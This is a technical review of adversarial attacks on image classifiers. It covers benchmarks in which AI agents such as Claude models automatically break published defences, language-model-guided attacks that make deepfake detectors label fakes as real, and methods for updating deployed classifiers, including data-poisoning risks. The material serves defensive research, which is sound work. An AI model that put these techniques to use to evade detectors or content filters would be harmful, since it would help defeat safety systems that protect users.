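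To find defences, Carlini and colleagues collected almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint archive over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000, and GPT-4o narrowed them to 1,652. From these, they picked by hand 211 papers that had public code and differed enough from one another. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it needed outdated software, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which are versions of real defences rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible.

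| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

Success on the teaching versions was a poor guide to success on the research implementations. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.5 did almost equally well on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research implementations.

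An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, shows where agents got stuck. They worked in four steps: get the defence to classify an image in a standard form, make its gradient available, run FGSM, and extend this to a multi-step attack. On the 51 research implementations, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 defences. In half of its 40 failures, it never got a working classifier to attack.

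Old software caused many of the failures. None of the models broke any of the 16 implementations written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Other failures came from conceptual mistakes in the attack itself. In one case, Sonnet 3.7 replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction.

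Much of the gap between teaching and research code therefore seems to come from software problems that a company could remove when testing its own classifier. Sonnet 3.7 broke half of the research implementations for which it obtained a gradient, although those may have been the easier ones. The cost was $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the attack paper did little to improve its success rate. Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the original fails, because their version may be simplified or use poor settings.

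These results come from 2025 models, and newer agents would probably do better. There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models, and the project's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, only cover models up to Sonnet 3.7. In related work on language models, agents in *Claudini* (2026) developed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated still holds for any fixed procedure, but agents can now do part of the work that was thought to require experts.

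### Language models that steer existing attacks

*ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) uses language models more narrowly, to tune three established attacks. One attack spreads small changes over the image, one alters a few important pixels, and one bends the image slightly. A vision-language model describes the image, and other language models use this description and earlier results to adjust the attacks' settings. The system then blends the three perturbations, scores the result and tries again.

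The researchers tested the method on 710 fake images, trying to make deepfake detectors label them as real. The surrogate models were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and the target was a ViT. All methods had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The similarity score equals 1 for identical images.

| Attack | Success on the ViT | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | 39.6% | 0.701 |
| PGD from AutoAttack | 19.6% | 0.563 |
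| Shifted gradients | 15.1% | 0.907 |
| Square Attack from AutoAttack | 7.6% | 0.719 |
| Momentum | 6.8% | 0.747 |
| Random resizing | 3.8% | 0.848 |
| Square Attack alone | 0.8% | 0.884 |

Five other baselines each succeeded on at most 6.1% of images. One of them, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded on 0.3%. ARMOR fooled both surrogates every time.

The comparison probably favours ARMOR, which uses the target's confidence to choose and blend perturbations, even though Lee and colleagues describe the target as inaccessible. The transferred attacks had no such feedback. The query attacks did surprisingly badly, given that Square Attack had fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every ImageNet photograph in its developers' tests, with a somewhat larger budget.

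Removing the image description reduced ARMOR's success to 0.6%, and averaging the three perturbations reduced it to 1.0%. The parts of the system clearly depend on one another. But no baseline used an ordinary optimiser to adjust the same three attacks with the same feedback, so it is unclear how much the language models' reasoning contributed.

### Estimating the risk from untested surrogates

A developer can test transferred attacks from only a few of the surrogates that an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing them all is infeasible and propose choosing surrogates by their similarity to the target. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The developer shows both networks the same images and records, within each network, how similar the internal responses to each pair of images are.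 CKA compares these two sets of similarities and gives a score from 0 to 1.

Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel suggest using at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, including some that score at least 0.55 and some that score at most 0.35. Similar surrogates should produce attacks that transfer well, while dissimilar ones may reveal different weaknesses. The developer can then fit a regression to the results to estimate the risk from untested surrogates.

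Suppose attacks from five surrogates succeed on 4%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 30% of images. If attackers choose a surrogate at random, the average success rate is 14%. If they all use the best one, it is 30%. An attacker who can upload all five versions of each picture will succeed on between 30% and 70% of pictures, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same images. The developer can find the exact figure by counting the images on which at least one attack succeeds.

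It is harder to draw conclusions about a sixth, untested surrogate. Attackers look for surrogates that work well, and a developer following Cox and Bunzel deliberately picks extreme cases, so neither choice is random. If all six were drawn at random from the same pool, the sixth would have a one-in-six chance of being the most damaging. With 24 tested surrogates, the chance for a new one would be one in 25.

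Cox and Bunzel report no experiment testing their method, and similarity may not capture everything that affects whether a surrogate's attacks transfer. Adversarial training and the size of the perturbation budget can both change how well they transfer. A new attack algorithm can also make every earlier estimate too low, as happened with the ensemble-trained networks. The estimate should therefore be reported with the attack algorithms and perturbation budget it applies to.

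### What the developer gets from a search

A successful search produces images that the classifier gets wrong. The developer can check them without trusting the program or agent that made them, by confirming that each is within the budget, still matches its label and fools the classifier after being saved as an ordinary image file. The developer can also retrain the classifier on them.

The attack is more useful for later tests than the images it produced. If the developer saves its code, settings and random seeds, others can reproduce the result and run the same attack on the next version of the classifier. Running the old images through the new version is quick, but a good score may mean only that the model has changed enough for those perturbations to stop working. The developer should therefore compute new images on the new version, and search for a new attack if the defence has changed.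 In the defence that Carlini broke three times, for example, the developers' fixes blocked the previous attack without making the classifier robust.

Automated search is practical for a small classifier. For the five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, Yao and colleagues' search took 9 to 13 hours on one graphics card. The attacks it found took 4 to 7 hours to run on the full test set, compared with 10 to 14 for AutoAttack. A developer could therefore rerun them overnight after each update.

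## Updating a deployed model when a new attack is found

An attack that gets past a deployed classifier keeps working until the operator changes the system, and no developer can train against every attack in advance. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a benchmark of many kinds of attack on which the best defence classified only 3.3% of images correctly under the attack that harmed it most. They argue that a defence should come with a quick way to update it. The full process is a loop:

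1. Find a new attack, by catching it in service, reading about it in a research paper or searching for it.
2. Collect or generate images altered by this attack, with their correct labels.
3. Adapt the model, usually by fine-tuning, which continues training from the current parameters instead of starting again.
4. Test the new version on unaltered images, on the new attack and on earlier attacks.
5. Release the new version if it passes, and keep looking for attacks.

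Published methods automate the model's adaptation to a new attack and most of the testing. Programs and agents can also do part of the search for attacks, but researchers who study updating usually assume that someone has already found the attack. They choose known attack algorithms and introduce them one at a time. They also have the correct labels, because they make the attacked images from labelled pictures. None of the methods described below includes a release procedure, such as trying the new version on a small share of uploads first, and none of their developers trained on attacks caught in a live service.

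### An early version: the model cascade

In *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018) trained a model against four attacks in turn: FGSM; a "virtual adversarial" attack, which looks for the direction that most disturbs the model's prediction; an "elastic" attack, which tries to keep the total change small; and PGD. Each round started from the parameters of the previous one.

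The model tended to lose robustness to attacks from early rounds. To prevent this, the researchers perturbed only 80% of the images with the newest attack and divided the other 20% equally among the earlier attacks. Repeating old material in this way is called replay. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks.

| Training | FGSM | Virtual adversarial | Elastic | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
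| Ordinary | 86.2% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| FGSM only | 12.0% | 36.5% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| PGD only | 30.7% | 29.3% | 35.4% | 63.5% |
| Cascade | 10.6% | 11.0% | 23.9% | 62.5% |

The cascade did best in every column, but the attacks were weak. The elastic attack took only five steps. Doubling the length of its search raised the error rate from 23.9% to 93.9%, although the longer search may also have changed the images more, because this attack has no fixed budget. The cascade also helped less against black-box attacks, which matter more for a deployed classifier. When the attacker used a substitute model trained on the target's labels, a version of the cascade designed for this case lowered the FGSM error from 66.9% to 59.2% but did not change the error from the elastic attack.

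### A standard that changes over time

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, define what an update process should achieve. Let K(t) be the set of attacks the defender knows at time t. It grows with each discovery, and nothing ever leaves it. The loss of the current model h_t is

L(h_t, t) = E_(x,y) [ max_{P ∈ K(t)} ℓ(h_t(P(x, y, h_t)), y) ]

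where P(x, y, h_t) is the image that attack P makes from x, and ℓ is the loss on one image. The maximum selects the most damaging known attack for each image. If the loss is the error rate, L is therefore 1 minus the union accuracy. The process achieves continual adaptive robustness if

- L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_unknown during a grace period Δt after the discovery of any attack, and
- L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_known at all other times, where δ_known is the smaller limit.

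Suppose an operator sets a limit of 70% error, loosened to 90% during a four-hour grace period. If a new attack reduces union accuracy from 35% to 12%, the error rises to 88%, which is still within the looser limit. The operator then has four hours to bring union accuracy back to at least 30%.

This standard counts time from when the defender discovers the attack, so a system can meet it while attackers exploit a weakness the defender has not noticed. The 2024 version by Dai, Xiang and colleagues was stricter because it also limited the error on unaltered images and under attacks known only to the attacker.

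### Why fine-tuning on the new attack is not enough

Fine-tuning adjusts parameters that the model also uses to resist earlier attacks. If the training images contain only the new attack, an adjustment that lowers the loss on it can raise the loss on an old one, and the training objective does not penalise the increase. Researchers call this decline in earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

Dai and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with four white-box attacks in sequence. The first was a multi-step attack that limits the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and altered images. The second, StAdv, distorts the image by moving pixels slightly. The third changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the fourth, ReColor, shifts the image's colours.

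The first model had 69.70% accuracy under the straight-line attack but only 2.08% under StAdv. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone raised accuracy under StAdv to 54.50% but lowered accuracy under the straight-line attack to 45.45%. Fine-tuning on both attacks still left only 57.07% accuracy under the straight-line attack, so about half of the 24-point fall probably came from a real conflict between the two attacks and the rest from forgetting.

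Forgetting was worse in the next update, where fine-tuning on the per-pixel attack alone reduced accuracy under StAdv from 54.50% to 11.17%. Accuracy under the straight-line attack rose to 70.53%, presumably because that attack resembles the per-pixel attack. How much a model forgets therefore seems to depend on how similar the old and new attacks are.

A developer still has the code for the old attacks and can compute new examples at any time. Dai and colleagues tested two kinds of replay. The first tries every known attack on each image and trains on the most damaging one, so each update takes longer as the list of attacks grows. The second is faster because it uses only one attack per batch, picked with a probability proportional to the model's recent error under that attack. If the error is 32% under one attack and 48% under another, the second attack has a 60% chance of being picked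 for each batch.

### A penalty on changes in the model's scores

Dai and colleagues also looked for a way to make one attack's training carry over to others. They proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far the attacks can move its scores. Let h(x) be the list of scores the model gives to image x before the softmax, and let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the sets of images that the two attacks may produce from x. If attack 1 causes the larger loss, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

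L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (1/n) Σ_i [ max_{x′ ∈ C₁(x_i)} ‖h(x′) − h(x_i)‖₂ + max_{x′ ∈ C₂(x_i)} ‖h(x′) − h(x_i)‖₂ ] + D

The sum runs over n sample images, and M₁ is the most that the loss can change when the scores move by a distance of 1. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If one attack moves an image's scores by at most 0.3 and the other by at most 0.9, the scores of the two attacked versions are at most 1.2 apart. For cross-entropy, M₁ is √2, so the two losses for this image differ by at most about 1.7.

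The last term, D = M₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n), allows for sampling error, where M₂ is the largest possible loss. With n = 10,000 images and 95% confidence (ρ = 0.05), D is about 0.014 · M₂.

This result suggests adding a penalty to the training loss:

L_reg = L + λ · (1/m) Σ_i max_{x′ ∈ C(x_i)} ‖h(x′) − h(x_i)‖₂

Here C is the set of images allowed by the attack in use, m is the number of training images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method approximates the maximum with a single gradient step to save time. A model that gave every image the same scores would have no penalty, so the objective must keep the ordinary loss for the model to be useful.

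The theorem is a reason to try the penalty, but it does not guarantee that the penalty prevents forgetting. It compares two attacks on one model, whereas forgetting is a difference between the models before and after an update. Dai and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. The theorem also does not apply directly to accuracy, because the error on an image jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary even when the scores barely change.

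### Results on three sets of images

The table shows union accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all the attacks known after each update, and how long the update took. The last column combines the faster replay with the penalty.

| Newest attack | New attack only | Thorough replay | Cheaper replay | Cheaper replay with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 41.05% (2.8 h) | 51.32% (4.0 h) | 48.13% (2.4 h) | 55.83% (3.5 h) |
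| Per-pixel | 7.95% (1.6 h) | 35.18% (5.6 h) | 28.96% (2.3 h) | 35.68% (2.9 h) |
| ReColor | 2.49% (3.1 h) | 36.02% (8.5 h) | 29.44% (2.3 h) | 34.92% (3.4 h) |

After the last update, adding the penalty to the faster replay method raised union accuracy by 5.48 points. Thorough replay without the penalty scored slightly higher but took two and a half times as long. The version with the penalty classified 87.62% of unaltered images correctly.

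Much of the benefit came before any update. The first model trained with the penalty had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv, an attack it had not been trained on, compared with 2.08% for the model trained without the penalty. The first model's union accuracy over all four attacks was already 31.27%, and three updates, which took almost ten hours in total, raised it to only 34.92%.

The first of these updates, which adapted the model to StAdv, also temporarily reduced accuracy under the per-pixel attack, which was not yet on the list of known attacks, from 34.00% to 15.36%. The last update, for ReColor, raised accuracy under that attack only from 72.16% to 72.35%. Testing the current model on ReColor before adapting would have shown that this update was unnecessary.

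Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and also with the per-pixel attack first. The table gives union accuracy after all four attacks. The last column is for a model trained from scratch on whichever of the four attacks was most damaging for each image.

| Images | First attack | Cheaper replay | With penalty | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
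| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line | 29.44% | 34.92% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Per-pixel | 37.23% | 38.24% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette | Straight-line | 36.31% | 42.62% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette | Per-pixel | 50.55% | 51.95% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | Straight-line | 10.57% | 8.11% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | Per-pixel | 15.83% | 15.96% | 19.15% |

The 5.48-point gain is therefore one of the better results. When training started with the per-pixel attack, the penalty added at most 1.4 points, and it made the result worse in one CIFAR-100 sequence. Without the penalty, starting with the per-pixel attack instead of the straight-line one raised final accuracy by 5 to 14 points, so the choice of initial attack had a larger effect than the penalty.

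Training from scratch usually gave a more robust model, but it took about 61 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.4 hours for the last update. An operator could release a fine-tuned model within hours while training a replacement from scratch.

During initial training, the penalty can use random noise instead of the attack, which saves computation. This improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks, but when Dai and colleagues used noise in fine-tuning, it often reduced union accuracy.

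### Learning from a few caught images

Dai and colleagues assume that the developer has the attack's code, but an operator who catches an attack on a deployed model may have only a few altered images. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023; since revised) presents a method designed for this situation. The method needs ten correctly labelled images per class for each new attack.

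The original classifier stays as it is, and the operator adds a separate defence model. The developer first trains this model on PGD examples computed on the original classifier. As in ensemble adversarial training, the attacks come from a fixed model. Each new attack then leads to an update:

1. Discard any caught images that the defence model already classifies correctly.
2. Add a new set of output classes. For the i-th attack, an image with the correct label y gets the label y + N·i, where N is the number of ordinary classes.
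3. Fine-tune the new part of the last layer and leave the layers that extract features unchanged.
4. For each class under the new attack, store a prototype, which is the average of the features extracted from its images. Later updates train on these prototypes as well as the new images.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, and "cat" is number 3. A cat altered by the second new attack gets the label 3 + 10 × 2 = 23. When the model predicts class 23, the system divides by 10 and keeps the remainder, 3, so the user still sees "cat". The separate classes let the model learn what cats look like under the new attack without overwriting what it learned about earlier attacks. After eight updates, the model has 90 output classes and 90 prototypes, and the operator doesn't need to store any of the caught pictures.

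A model can easily overfit to ten images per class. The initial training therefore includes empty "virtual" classes, which push the features of the existing classes into a smaller space and leave room for later attacks.

A small third network takes each image and outputs two weights, w₁ and w₂. The final scores are w₁ times the original classifier's scores plus w₂ times the defence model's scores. Ideally, the original classifier gets most of the weight on unaltered images, and the defence model gets most of it on attacked ones. Without this weighting, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.8% to 55.9%.

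### Accuracy after each update

Wang, Ling and colleagues introduced eight new attacks after PGD. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over all the attacks introduced so far. The figures for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, are for the newest attack only, and every attack in that test limited how much each pixel could change.

| Update | Limit on the newest CIFAR-10 attack | CIFAR-10, average so far | ImageNet-100, newest attack |
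|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | Per-pixel | 94.5% | 83.7% |
| 1 | Per-pixel | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| 2 | Per-pixel | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| 3 | Straight-line distance | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| 4 | Straight-line distance | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 5 | Sum of all changes | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| 6 | Sum of all changes | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| 7 | Number of pixels | 82.8% | 82.2% |
| 8 | Number of pixels | 78.2% | 81.9% |

On ImageNet-100, the system classified 88.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.8% for the original classifier. The steady results under attack are less surprising because the attacks were closely related variants of FGSM and PGD. Each result covers only the newest attack, so the results don't show whether the system lost accuracy on earlier ones.

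Average accuracy fell by 16 points in the harder CIFAR-10 test. A version with plenty of images and a separate defence model for each attack still averaged 95.2% at the end, so most of the decline came from the limits on data and memory. In a shorter test with three updates, removing the prototypes lowered average accuracy from 85.3% to 78.5%.

The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the nine attacks, so union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under every attack) could be anywhere from zero to 78.2% after the last update, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same images.

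To avoid storing old images, Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, alter and mix new images to create substitutes. They report results close to, or better than, those from training on all the attacks together, but *SHIELD* (2025) points out that they tested only two or three attacks.

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) tests a defence on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The system shares a set of small add-on networks between attacks and learns a different way of combining them for each attack. The paper reports 38.21% union accuracy under three attacks with different kinds of limit, compared with 36.94% for the best alternative.

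That figure is probably too high. For all seven methods in the comparison, the reported union accuracy equals the accuracy under the most damaging single attack, to two decimal places. This would require every image classified correctly under that attack to be classified correctly under the other two. The paper may have reported the lowest of the three accuracies instead of counting the images classified correctly under all three attacks.

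### What the methods take for granted

Wang, Ling and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew nothing about it. They computed the attacks on the original classifier alone, then gave the images to the whole system. The denoiser that won the NIPS 2017 competition also did well in tests of this kind but failed against an adaptive attack.

An attacker who knew about the weighting network could try to make it give most of the weight to the original classifier, which is easy to fool. An outsider could also run a query attack on the combined system without knowing how it works. The main results include neither kind of attack. Dai and colleagues used a stricter test that computed white-box attacks on each updated model, so their much lower accuracies are not comparable. PubDef relies on the narrower assumption that attackers will use transferred attacks similar to the fixed set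 used in its training.

Someone must also notice the attack before the model can be updated. Wang, Ling and colleagues expect web crawlers, security staff and users to supply images of it. At ten images per class, an update needs 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100. If an operator noticed only 1% of successful attacks, about 100,000 would succeed before the ImageNet-100 system could adapt. A nudity filter has fewer classes and would need fewer images.

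Adversarial images that are caught also need correct labels, which the classifier cannot supply because it gets these images wrong. Dai, Xiang and colleagues suggest that a detector could select suspicious images for a person to label. The detector would also need to resist attacks.

Accepting pictures from outside also lets attackers tamper with the update, an attack called data poisoning. They could submit pictures with wrong labels, or flood the system with examples that reduce its accuracy on ordinary uploads. Small sets of images are especially vulnerable. If one of the ten images behind a prototype is mislabelled, the prototype moves a tenth of the way towards that image's features, and if three are mislabelled, it moves three-tenths of the way towards their average.

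*Continual Adversarial Defense* assumes correct labels, so its results do not show how much poisoning the method could tolerate. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studied poisoning in general continual learning, without adversarial training. Poisoning 10 of 100 successive tasks slowed the learning of two standard methods. The one that replays stored examples did much worse than penalty-based methods when poisoning was frequent.

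Adapting a model to correctly labelled pictures from one attack could also weaken it against another. When Dai and colleagues adapted their model to StAdv, its accuracy under the per-pixel attack fell by more than half. An attacker might therefore let the operator catch one attack in order to make another more effective. Testing each new version on a wide range of attacks, including some not yet seen in service, would help the operator notice such a loss of accuracy before release.

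An operator that can work out how an attack was made can discard the submitted pictures and run the attack on its own labelled images. This is safer because it removes the risk of wrong labels, and it provides as many examples as the training needs. It is straightforward for a published attack, but an operator may be unable to work out the algorithm from a few unexplained pictures.
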